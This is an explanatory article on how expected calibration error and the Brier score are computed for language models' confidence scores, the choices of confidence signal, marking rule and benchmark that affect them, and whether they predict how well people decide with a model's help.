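# Expected calibration error and the Brier score for language models: what they measure and whether they predict how well people decide

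## What calibration is and what is being asked of its scores

Expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score are two ways of scoring stated probabilities against what happened. Researchers use both to check whether a language model's confidence in its answers matches how often those answers are right. For example, a tenant might ask a model whether a lease clause allows subletting, and the model might answer yes, "80% sure". The tenant can accept the answer, go with their own reading of the clause, or spend an afternoon checking, and the 80% is supposed to help them choose.

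That 80%, written as 0.8, is a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 taken as the model's probability that its answer is correct. Once the truth is known, the answer can be given a correctness label, 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Accuracy is the share of answers labeled 1. Calibration is agreement between confidence and how often answers are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with 100 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8. If the confidence is calibrated, about 80 of them should be correct.

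Calibration is a property of a batch of answers, not of a single answer about a lease, and it depends on which answers are in the batch. Suppose a model attaches 80% to every answer and is right on 95% of geography questions and 65% of legal ones, with equal numbers of each. It is perfectly calibrated over the whole batch, but for legal questions like the tenant's, 80% is 15 points too high. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration relative to a way of grouping the cases. In the weakest version, all the cases form one group, and a model that gives the overall frequency every time counts as calibrated.

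Discrimination, the other property of a confidence score, is how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever scale it uses. Psychologists call it metacognitive sensitivity. A common measure is the AUROC, which *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) defines as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. If ties count as half, an uninformative confidence score gets 0.5 and one that separates the answers perfectly gets 1.

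The two properties come apart easily. Here are three imaginary models that each answer 100 questions and get 80 right:

| Confidence the model gives | Calibrated? | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% on every answer | Yes | 0.5 |
| 100% on 60 answers, all right; 50% on 40 answers, half of them right | Yes | 0.875 |
| 100% on the 80 right answers; 99% on the 20 wrong ones | No | 1 |

The model that always gives 80% is calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so a user learns its overall accuracy but not which answers to check. The 100%-and-99% pattern comes from *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026). A user who took those scores at face value would accept all 20 errors, but one who had learned that this model gives 99% to its wrong answers would catch them all.

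Li and Steyvers (2025) note in *Beyond Accuracy* that developers can often fix calibration after training by rescaling the scores, but improving discrimination typically requires changes to the model's architecture or training. If a model gives every answer a score of 80%, rescaling changes them all to the same new score, which still can't help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

Language models have some of both problems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when models are asked to state their confidence in words or numbers, their answers are mostly too high. Servajean and Servajean tested discrimination in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice language tasks. All three models' confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones to a real degree, but less well than an ideal observer could have with the same evidence.

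### Where the two scores came from

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting and is more than sixty years older than expected calibration error. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) tried to settle a long quarrel among meteorologists about how to grade forecasts. One complaint was that forecasters learned to game the grading system by forecasting something other than what they expected. Brier proposed that they state probabilities and be graded on the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, so that lower scores are better. A forecaster then does best, on average, by stating the probability they believe. Statisticians now call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

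Brier's own example shows how a forecaster who knows only how often it rains would score. It rained on 3 of 10 occasions. Someone who forecast a 30% chance every time would have been calibrated and would have scored 0.42 on Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 (best) to 2. The actual forecasts, which varied between occasions, scored 0.19.

Brier's paper also treats usefulness more carefully than much of the later work does. It opens with the objection that the best-scoring forecasts may not be the most useful. It then compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies for 85 forecasts. The match was poor, as rain followed only about half of the forecasts of 80% or more. Brier adds that even a good match would not be enough to show how useful the forecasts were, because usefulness also depends on how often the forecaster gives a probability near 0 or 1.

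ECE came out of machine learning, where Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014) used it in *Binary Classifier Calibration* to compare methods for correcting a classifier's probabilities. They sorted predictions into ten bins by stated probability, took the gap in each bin between the average probability and the observed frequency, and averaged the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. The usual citation for ECE is their 2015 follow-up, *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*. It reports ECE alongside separate measures of discrimination, and one of its simulations shows why. A classifier with 99% accuracy and a perfect ranking of the two classes still had an ECE of 0.14. Simple corrections reduced the ECE to 0.01 or below without changing the ranking.

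Guo and colleagues then used ECE as their main measure in the 2017 paper that made calibration a standard topic for neural networks. They compared a small image classifier of 1990s design with a 110-layer network. The large network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the small network's confidence roughly matched its accuracy. They also measured the calibration of a different probability, the probability that the network's own answer was correct, whereas Naeini and colleagues, like Brier, had used the probability of an event. Most work on language models has followed Guo and colleagues in this.

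Guo and colleagues say that good confidence estimates matter partly because they help to establish trustworthiness with the user. Their experiments used image and document datasets and did not involve users.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes ECE as the common way to measure miscalibration, and papers on language models now often report it together with the Brier score. The two measures can rank methods differently. *Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity* (2024) compares two ways of getting confidence scores from GPT-3.5-Turbo on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The first method had an ECE of 0.086 and a Brier score of 0.189, while the second had an ECE of 0.088 and a Brier score of 0.170. The second was marginally worse on ECE but clearly better on the Brier score. A developer choosing between them would want to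 know which measure matters to the people who will read the confidence scores.

### What a user could gain

Most studies of this put people in a situation like the tenant's. In the set-up that Li and Steyvers describe, a model makes a recommendation, a person accepts or overrides it, and the researcher checks the person's final answer. Team performance is how well the person decides with the model's help, usually measured as the accuracy of those final answers.

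Uplift is how much a person's performance improves when they have the model's help, or when they also see its confidence. Complementarity is harder to achieve. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the team being more accurate than either the person or the model alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes two results that show the difference between uplift and complementarity. Both come from one group of researchers, who used the same experimental design for several tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%, which is complementarity. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. The people gained 14 points of uplift, but they would have done better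 still by leaving the task to the AI. The second pattern is closer to the average that Vaccaro and colleagues found across 106 experiments, in which people with AI help did better than people alone but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Reliance is how often, and on which questions, a person follows the model's advice. Good reliance, which means following the model when it is right and ignoring it when it is wrong, does not guarantee good decisions. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives an example. Avery is right 80% of the time alone, Blake is right 50% of the time, and they share a model that is right only 10% of the time. Both can tell perfectly when the model is correct, so both have near-perfect reliance, but with the model Avery is right 82% of the time and Blake 55%. The difference comes from how well each person does after rejecting the advice, which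 a measure of reliance leaves out.

### What Devic and colleagues asked for

In *From Calibration to Collaboration* (June 2025), Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues reviewed 40 methods for estimating how far to trust a language model's output. The methods' stated purpose was to help users make decisions. Most of the papers tested them on simple question-answering tasks, using standard calibration measures such as ECE and the Brier score, and few included studies with people. The review recommends finding out how such scores relate to the performance of people working with the model, compared with people who get the model's advice without any confidence attached and people who get no advice.

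Devic and colleagues cite a precedent from language processing, where researchers checked ROUGE, an automatic score for summaries, and BLEU, one for translations, against human judgements. ROUGE correlated with those judgements, but BLEU sometimes correlated poorly, and attention moved to newer measures. Without similar evidence for calibration scores, Devic and colleagues write, the field risks "flying blind". The evidence they ask for is harder to get, because people can judge a translation by reading it, whereas testing whether a confidence score improves decisions requires people to make decisions with and without it. They also accept that lower ECE and Brier scores may already be useful where no person reads the confidence, such as in a system that answers only when its confidence is high enough.

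Arguments about calibration scores often run three questions together, and it is possible to answer yes to one and no to the next.

One question is whether the score is computed correctly. ECE depends on correct labels and on enough answers to fill the bins. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) checked its automatic marking against 1,200 human verdicts. Of the answers people judged correct, the marking had missed 53% from one model and 26% from another, largely because it failed when the right answer was part of a longer sentence. With labels like those, even a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident. In small samples, chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), in which GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 estimated success rates on benchmark tasks, accounts for this by simulating a perfectly calibrated forecaster 10,000 times to see how large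 an ECE arises by chance.

Another question is whether a correctly computed score measures calibration. The Brier score only partly measures it, because it also rewards discrimination and depends on how hard the outcomes are to predict. In *Scalable Delphi*, both models had Brier scores of about 0.13, and miscalibration contributed only about 0.006 of that. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* argues that both ECE and the Brier score mix how much a model knows with how well its confidence tracks what it knows. ECE is meant to measure calibration alone, and a model that always gives 80% confidence can get a perfect score if 80% of its answers are correct. But if a model always gives 90%, its ECE will improve as its accuracy rises towards 90%, even though its confidence has become no more informative.

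The last question is whether the score predicts how much users gain, which even a sound measure of calibration could fail to do. A model's accuracy is itself an unreliable guide. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a user study in which a better model made the human-AI team perform worse, and they describe determining when such teams succeed as an open problem. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference, on average, in human-AI performance between experiments that displayed the AI's confidence and those that didn't. This is discouraging for confidence displays in general, but it doesn't test calibration scores, because it doesn't compare well-calibrated confidence with poorly calibrated confidence.

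A November 2026 experiment, *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, did vary the quality of the probabilities people saw. In it, 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed cancer. They practised with an image classifier that was right 94% of the time, then took a test without it to measure what they had learned. During practice, one group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were too cautious for a model that accurate. A second group saw recalibrated probabilities, and a third saw only yes-or-no verdicts. People's own calibration error fell by about a third in the first group and barely changed in the other two, while accuracy rose by a similar three or four points in all three. The recalibrated probabilities had the better ECE but did less to improve people's calibration.

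## Choosing the questions, the confidence signal and the test of correctness

An image classifier like the one in the blood-cell experiment outputs a probability with each classification, so there is little doubt about which number to score. A language model outputs text, and to compute its ECE or Brier score, an evaluator has to choose the questions, the number that counts as the model's confidence in each answer, and the method for marking answers right or wrong.

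Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that expected calibration error and the Brier score need only a confidence score and a correctness label for each answer, and that most benchmarks (published question sets with a marking scheme) already supply these. But there are several ways to get each, and the choice can determine which model or method scores best.

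### Where the confidence score comes from

As it writes, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(\text{answer}) = P(w_1) \times P(w_2 \mid w_1) \times \cdots \times P(w_T \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{T-1})$$

Here $w_1$ to $w_T$ are the answer's $T$ tokens in order, and each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and the tokens before it. The product shrinks as answers get longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer gets 0.81 and a ten-token answer gets 0.35. Researchers often correct for this by taking the $T$-th root, which gives 0.9 in both cases. Neither the product nor its root is quite the probability that the answer is correct. If a model splits its probability evenly between "Paris" and "the city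 of Paris", the product for each answer is at most 0.5, even if the model would never name another city.

People who run a model on their own machines can read these probabilities. For commercial models, access depends on the company. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models. They could get probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each step from GPT-4o, and no usable probabilities from DeepSeek's models or OpenAI's o3. They also had a problem with models that reason before answering, because once the reasoning contains "the answer should be C", the probability of writing "C" at the end is high whether or not C is right.

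The simplest alternative is to ask the model how sure it is. This stated confidence needs no special access and a user can read it directly, but it is coarse. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that on the usual scale of 0 to 100, the three numbers each model gave most often made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Asking for a number from 0 to 20 instead improved discrimination, measured relative to the models' accuracy.

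Another approach is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's wording, and measure how often the answers agree. If eight of ten replies to the tenant say that the lease allows subletting, the confidence score is 0.8. Researchers usually use a second model to judge whether differently worded replies mean the same thing. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) tests several signals of this kind with ten samples per question. One is semantic entropy, which groups the replies by meaning and measures how spread out they are. AUROC can use entropy directly, but ECE and the Brier score require converting it to a probability of being correct. A user could collect ten replies by hand, but someone who reads only one can't see how well it agrees with the others.

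The last confidence signal is hedging in the text itself, such as "probably" or "I'm not certain". Every reader sees it, and it is their only sign of confidence when no number appears. It is also the hardest signal to score, because there is no standard way to turn "probably" into a number. Michael and colleagues dropped 54 replies in which models wrote things like "maybe" because they had not planned a way to score them.

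Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the other way round. A low ECE for token probabilities therefore gives the tenant no reason to trust a reply of "80% sure".

### The same answer with a different score

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much the result depends on procedure alone. They tested five open models on four question sets, for 20 settings in total. Each model gave a short answer and stated the probability that it was correct. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the correctness label fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when measuring its token probability. One version used the bare question, and another used the full prompt that had produced the answer, including its request for a best guess and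 a probability.

| Average over 20 settings | Token probability after the bare question | Token probability after the full prompt | Stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECE | 0.309 | 0.308 | 0.433 |
| AUROC | 0.568 | 0.757 | 0.702 |

Stated confidence separates right from wrong answers better than token probability does after the bare question, but worse than it does after the full prompt. Averaging happens to make the two ECE figures for token probability look identical. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question, too low in 18 of the 20 settings, and 0.732 after the full prompt, too high in all 20.

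Within individual settings, the ECE gap between stated and token confidence changed by 0.287 on average, nearly as much as the average gap of 0.304. The AUROC gap changed by 0.189 on average, more than the average gap of 0.145. On each measure, the better signal changed in 8 of the 20 settings, counting only changes too large to attribute to sampling error.

The bare question is an extreme choice, though. Kim and Kang also tried a prompt that asked for a short answer without mentioning confidence. Switching from that prompt to the full one changed the gap by only 0.113 in ECE and 0.050 in AUROC, with no clear reversals. A chat model would probably answer a bare question in a full sentence, which may be why it gives a two-word answer such a low probability. Kim and Kang recommend measuring token probabilities with the prompt that will be used in practice.

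When Kim and Kang supplied answers for the models to rate, the models' stated confidence was 0.114 higher for a correct answer in the benchmark's preferred spelling than for the same answer in another accepted spelling. It was only 0.056 higher for correct answers than for plausible wrong ones.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests that stated confidence reflects how likely a model is to stand by its answer more than whether the answer is correct. Four models without step-by-step reasoning answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence. Kumaran then showed each model its own answer and had it choose between giving that answer to a user and replying "I don't know". The models' numerical ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities.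 Stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness, by 0.16 in AUROC on average across all the models and conditions in the study.

That gap could arise simply because a model withholds every answer below some level of confidence. Confidence would then predict withholding better than it predicts correctness, even if it were a genuine estimate of correctness. Kumaran checked this by removing from stated confidence whatever the token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the model's choice (median AUROC 0.64) but no longer predicted correctness (0.49, about the same as guessing). This seems to rule out the simplest version of the explanation, at least to the extent that token probabilities capture the model's knowledge.

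Kumaran read the token probabilities in the prompt where the model chose its answer. In Kim and Kang's study, token probabilities also beat stated confidence when read there. This advantage may not extend to models that reason before answering. When Kumaran tested such models, stated confidence had the higher AUROC in four of seven comparisons.

### Marking the answers

A program can mark some tasks by checking whether a short answer exactly matches the reference answer, whether code passes its unit tests (small programs that check its output), or whether the final number in a mathematics problem is right. The choice of marking rule still affects the results. Kim and Kang usually accepted an answer that contained the reference answer or was contained in it. Requiring an exact match instead lowered measured accuracy by about 11 points, which made overconfident signals look worse and underconfident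 ones look better, although the models' answers and confidence had not changed.

When the wording of answers varies too much for a matching rule, researchers often use another language model as a judge. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes a procedure in which the judge receives the question, the model's answer and the reference answer, and decides whether the two answers match rather than assessing correctness independently.

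Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 61 marked answers automatically. Only 14 of those checked the automatic marks against human ones. Such a check doesn't have to take long. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) compared its automatic judge with human readings of 100 randomly chosen outputs and found one disagreement, over a long paraphrased answer.

Even random labelling errors distort the scores. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to a batch of answers and is right on exactly 90% of them. If the judge gets a random tenth of the labels wrong, measured accuracy falls to 82% and the model looks eight points overconfident. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) derives the average loss in AUROC when half the answers are right as about $\varepsilon\,|2A-1|$, where $\varepsilon$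 is the share of wrong labels and $A$ is the true AUROC. With a tenth of the labels wrong, a perfect signal scores 0.90 instead of 1, while a signal with a true AUROC of 0.60 loses only 0.02. Random errors therefore narrow the measured gap between good signals and poor ones.

Ilia and Aziz saw something similar with real judges. They ranked seven confidence signals by AUROC using human marks, then again using automatic marks of varying quality. With poor judges, the signal that ranked first on human marks often came fourth to sixth.

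Marking errors that depend on the answer's length are worse, because they can favor one confidence signal over another. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, tested eight confidence signals with seven marking rules. Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers low confidence. Some marking rules based on word overlap, including a common version of ROUGE, also tend to fail long answers, even correct ones. Low confidence then appears to predict wrong answers, when both partly depend on length. Under such rules, answer length alone did about as well as real confidence signals, but it ranked last when models judged the answers.

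Santilli and colleagues compared the rules with human marks on 450 answers and found that model judges agreed best with people, so they recommend using them. They warn that if the same model judges the answers and produces the confidence scores, its errors in the two tasks could be correlated.

Reference answers are sometimes wrong. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark meant to be hard for the best models. They could confirm only 668 as published, corrected another 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the verified version. A model that is confident and right will look overconfident wherever the reference answer is wrong, so these errors probably account for some of the calibration error reported on this exam.

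An open-ended reply can be partly right, so a single score of 1 or 0 may not describe it. Suppose the model tells the tenant that the lease allows subletting, that the landlord must agree in writing, and that the new occupant takes over all liability for the rent. The first two claims might be right and the third wrong. Researchers can split the reply into claims and mark each one, but *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) cautions that judging single claims, like grouping replies by meaning, can introduce its own errors.

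Amit and colleagues avoid judges by using long tasks with only one correct output, such as multiplying two matrices, so that a program can mark every entry. Across more than 50 models, ECE changed little with the size of the pieces they marked. AUROC changed a good deal, because confidence separated right from wrong better for larger pieces, such as whole rows, than for single entries. An AUROC for a long answer therefore means little unless the researchers say what they counted as one item. Their method also doesn't work for the tenant's question, because it has many acceptable answers.

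### Hard questions, easy questions and realistic ones

Michael and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance, then compared the 11 models' stated confidence with their accuracy on several tests. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate. But they were mostly overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have long observed in people and call the hard-easy effect.

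A science quiz and a logic test differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, a test that varies difficulty and little else. The model receives a person's sex and an age they have already reached, guesses their age at death, and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. US actuarial tables supply the true chance. Average confidence was 34% for the one-year range, where the true chance was 10%, and 81% for the 20-year range, where the true chance was 92%. Some models had evidently memorized the tables, but the pattern remained when the researchers excluded replies that showed signs of memorization.

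Their explanation is that confidence responds to difficulty less than accuracy does. A model that always said 80% would show the effect in its purest form. This makes it risky to compare scores across benchmarks, as two of their models show:

| Test | GPT-4o: accuracy / confidence | GPT-4o: ECE | o3: accuracy / confidence | o3: ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SciQ (science questions) | 97% / 92% | 0.05 | 98% / 83% | 0.15 |
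| SAT reading | 93% / 79% | 0.15 | 98% / 76% | 0.22 |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 85% / 93% | 0.08 | 86% / 83% | 0.04 |
| LSAT logic | 36% / 86% | 0.50 | 97% / 82% | 0.15 |

GPT-4o is better calibrated on two tests and o3 on the other two, so an average would depend on which tests it included. GPT-4o was nearly as confident on the LSAT questions as on the other tests, but it got almost two-thirds of them wrong. Calibration errors are even larger on Humanity's Last Exam, where *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports ECEs from 0.47 to 0.85 for ten models. This shows that the models stay confident on questions chosen to make them fail, but the figures are a poor guide to calibration error on ordinary questions.

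The same effect complicates comparisons over time, because a fixed benchmark gets easier as models improve, and overconfidence on it can turn into underconfidence.

Devic and colleagues examined the 22 benchmarks that at least two of their 40 surveyed papers had used. Fifteen were multiple choice, if tasks with a fixed list of categories are included. To judge how realistic each benchmark was, they asked whether it relates to a task someone might want a model's help with, whether its questions resemble what people would type, and whether people find those questions hard. Only Natural Questions and NQ-Open met all three criteria, and both consist of real Google searches. None of the 22 involved decisions where a mistake could do harm.

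Only one benchmark, AmbigQA, contained deliberate ambiguity. This matters for the tenant because a lease clause can have two readings that courts would disagree on. A well-calibrated model should then give a confidence near 50%, however much law it knows. A benchmark where every question has one agreed answer can't show whether a model does this. Devic and colleagues suggest FolkTexts as a better test. In it, models predict facts about people from US Census data, and people with the same recorded features often have different outcomes. Some methods of getting confidence scores that work elsewhere do poorly on it.

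Researchers keep returning to multiple choice because it avoids most of the marking problems above. More realistic questions usually have less reliable labels, so a study may need both kinds of question, with people marking at least some of the realistic ones.

### What a report needs to state

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found calibration results in none of them. Researchers who do publish such results have no agreed format. Kim and Kang offer a checklist for comparing stated and token confidence, and the problems with judges and question sets suggest a few additions. For someone else to reproduce a score, they would need:

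- the model version, the full prompt and the sampling settings, including the scale on which the model stated its confidence
- for token probabilities, the exact text that came before the answer and the way the researchers combined the tokens
- the marking rule, and for a model judge, its name, its prompt and how often it agreed with people
- the version of the question set, and which questions the researchers dropped
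- accuracy, average confidence and AUROC alongside ECE, with the choice of bins and an interval for any difference between methods

Dropped questions are easy to overlook. Michael and colleagues kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which left 86 of the 230 LSAT questions and 2,503 of the 3,270 in BoolQ. ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so it helps to compare the model's average confidence with its accuracy. GPT-4o's ECE of 0.08 on BoolQ equals the gap between its average confidence of 93% and its accuracy of 85%, so nearly all of the error was overconfidence.

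## Computing expected calibration error and catching its errors

An evaluator who has a confidence score and a correctness label for every answer can compute ECE in four steps:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, usually 10 or 15 of equal width.
2. Put each answer in the bin that contains its confidence score.
3. In each bin, work out the average confidence and the accuracy, and take the size of the gap between them.
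4. Average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers.

As a formula:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $M$ is the number of bins, $N$ is the number of answers, $n_m$ is the number in bin $m$, and $\text{acc}_m$ and $\text{conf}_m$ are that bin's accuracy and average confidence.

A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, trace these diagrams back to tables that meteorologists were making by 1920. Good diagrams also show how many answers lie at each confidence level. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) does this by overlaying histograms of right and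 wrong answers, and it marks the model's average confidence and accuracy with a cross.

Three imaginary assistants show what ECE rewards. Each answers the same 200 questions and gets 140 right.

| Assistant | Confidence and results | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.7 on all 200 (140 right) | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.9 on 100 (90 right); 0.5 on 100 (50 right) | 0 | 0.74 |
| C | 1.0 on 100 (90 right); 0.8 on 100 (50 right) | 0.2 | 0.74 |

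C's gaps are 0.1 and 0.3, and each applies to half the answers, so its ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.2. On a reliability diagram, A is one point on the diagonal, B is two points on it, and C is two points below it. C sorts the questions exactly as B does, but its confidence levels don't match its accuracy.

The zeros for A and B depend on counts that match their confidence exactly. With real data, ECE uses a limited sample to estimate the gap that would appear over endless similar questions. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, prefer to read the first "E" in ECE as "estimated" for this reason. The estimate can be too low or too high, and even an accurate one can miss things that matter.

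### A constant score looks perfect

Like the earlier model that gives 80% to every answer, A gets a perfect ECE even though its scores are uninformative. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, call this "predictor collapse" and warn that measures based on bins can reward it. A developer who tuned a system only to minimize ECE could end up with one like A.

This error shows up as a histogram with nearly all answers at one confidence level and an AUROC near 0.5. Publishing both alongside ECE lets readers catch it. A and B also differ in their Brier scores.

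Milder versions of the problem occur in real models. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. On the science quiz OpenBookQA, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 78.8% to 86.2% and its ECE fell from 0.190 to 0.115. The model still gave nearly every answer a probability close to 1, even though the lower ECE suggests better calibration.

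The published numbers show this even without the histogram. If all the error is overconfidence, as it nearly was for GPT-4o on BoolQ, accuracy plus ECE equals average confidence. That sum is about 0.98 both before and after training, so the model's average confidence stayed about the same while its accuracy rose.

By contrast, training the same model directly on correct answers barely changed its accuracy, at 79.2%, but lowered ECE to 0.046 and spread out the confidence scores. Yaldiz and colleagues recommend reading ECE together with the reliability diagram and the histogram, and treating a model whose scores all cluster together as uncalibrated for practical purposes.

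### Errors can cancel inside a bin

Suppose a model assigns 0.81 confidence to 100 answers and gets 89 right, then assigns 0.89 to another 100 and gets 81 right. Both scores are off by eight percentage points. But all 200 answers fall in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the ECE is 0.

This example is a little unnatural because the model is less accurate where it is more confident, but errors can also cancel when accuracy rises with confidence. If 75% of the answers at 0.81 were right and 95% of those at 0.89, the bin's average confidence and accuracy would both still be 0.85, even though every score would be off by six points.

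Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, the binned calibration error is never higher than the true error but can be much lower. For any choice of bins, there is a case where the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49.

They then looked for hidden error in a real image classifier, after adjusting its probabilities with a standard recalibration method. With 15 bins and 25,000 test images, the calibration error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that. These figures are root-mean-square gaps, which give large gaps more weight than ECE does, but ordinary ECE showed the same pattern.

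A sign of cancellation is that the measured error keeps rising as the bins get narrower, on a test set large enough to rule out chance. The obvious remedy is to use narrower bins. This is often easy with language models that state their confidence, because they use only a few round numbers and an evaluator can give each number its own bin. Błasiok and Nakkiran suggest the same for weather forecasters who give probabilities only in multiples of 10%. In the example above, separate bins for 0.81 and 0.89 would give the correct ECE of 0.08.

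### Small samples make good models look bad

Narrower bins hold fewer answers, which creates an error in the other direction. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has confidence scores close to 0.7 on 200 answers, and an evaluator sorts them by confidence into ten bins of 20. Each bin should contain 14 correct answers on average, but some will contain 12 or 17 by chance.

The accuracy of $n$ answers that each have probability $p$ of being right has a standard deviation of

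$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{20}} \approx 0.10$$

ECE uses the average size of the gap, which for a bell-shaped distribution is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. The average gap in each bin is therefore about 0.08. Since ECE ignores the sign of the gaps, a bin with too many right answers cannot offset one with too few, and the average over all ten bins is also about 0.08. The model is perfectly calibrated, but it gets a score that many papers would report as mild miscalibration.

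More generally, for $N$ answers in $M$ equally full bins, a perfectly calibrated model with accuracy near $p$ can expect

$$\text{ECE} \approx 0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\,M}{N}}$$

Halving this takes four times as many answers. With 2,000 answers instead of 200, the figure is about 0.026.

On a fresh set of 200 questions, assistants A and B would no longer have an ECE of zero, even if both were perfectly calibrated. A would average about 0.026 and B about 0.032, because A's answers form one group of 200 while B's form two groups of 100. A would therefore tend to get the better score, even though it is less informative. C's score would hardly change, because its true gaps are so large that random increases and decreases in them would roughly cancel out.

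Roelofs and colleagues found the same pattern with realistic confidence scores. They simulated the outputs of well-known image classifiers, so that they knew the true calibration error, and found that the upward bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. They needed more than 10,000 answers to tell a model with a calibration error of 2% from a calibrated one, and with fewer than 500 they could reliably detect only errors above 10%. Their figures are root-mean-square gaps too, so they don't translate exactly to ECE, but they suggest that a few hundred questions are often too few to compare methods reliably.

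An evaluator can check for this problem with the kind of simulation that *Scalable Delphi* used. The evaluator keeps the model's confidence scores, replaces each correctness label with a random one that is 1 with probability equal to the confidence score, and computes the ECE with the same bins. Repeating this a few thousand times gives a range of simulated ECEs. If the model's real ECE falls well inside that range, the data give no good evidence of miscalibration.

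It is also possible to correct the estimate. On average, the squared gap in a bin equals the true squared gap plus the variance due to chance, and an evaluator can estimate that variance and subtract it:

$$(\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}_m(1-\text{acc}_m)}{n_m - 1}$$

For a bin of 20 answers with confidence 0.7 and 16 right, the squared gap is 0.0100 and the correction is 0.0084, which leaves 0.0016. If 14 are right instead, the squared gap is 0 and the result is −0.0111. The evaluator keeps the negative values because they cancel the positive ones that chance produces in other bins. The evaluator then averages over all the bins and takes the square root, or reports zero if the average is negative.

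Kumar and colleagues borrowed this debiased estimate from meteorology. They proved that the number of answers it needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, rather than linearly as with the usual estimate.

Equal-mass bins, which each contain the same number of answers, are another improvement. Many models give most of their answers high confidence, so equal-width bins put nearly everything in the top bin or two. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins gave less biased results for every binned estimate they tested. These bins are harder to use with stated confidence. If a model states 95% confidence for half its answers, an evaluator can only divide those identical scores into several bins arbitrarily.

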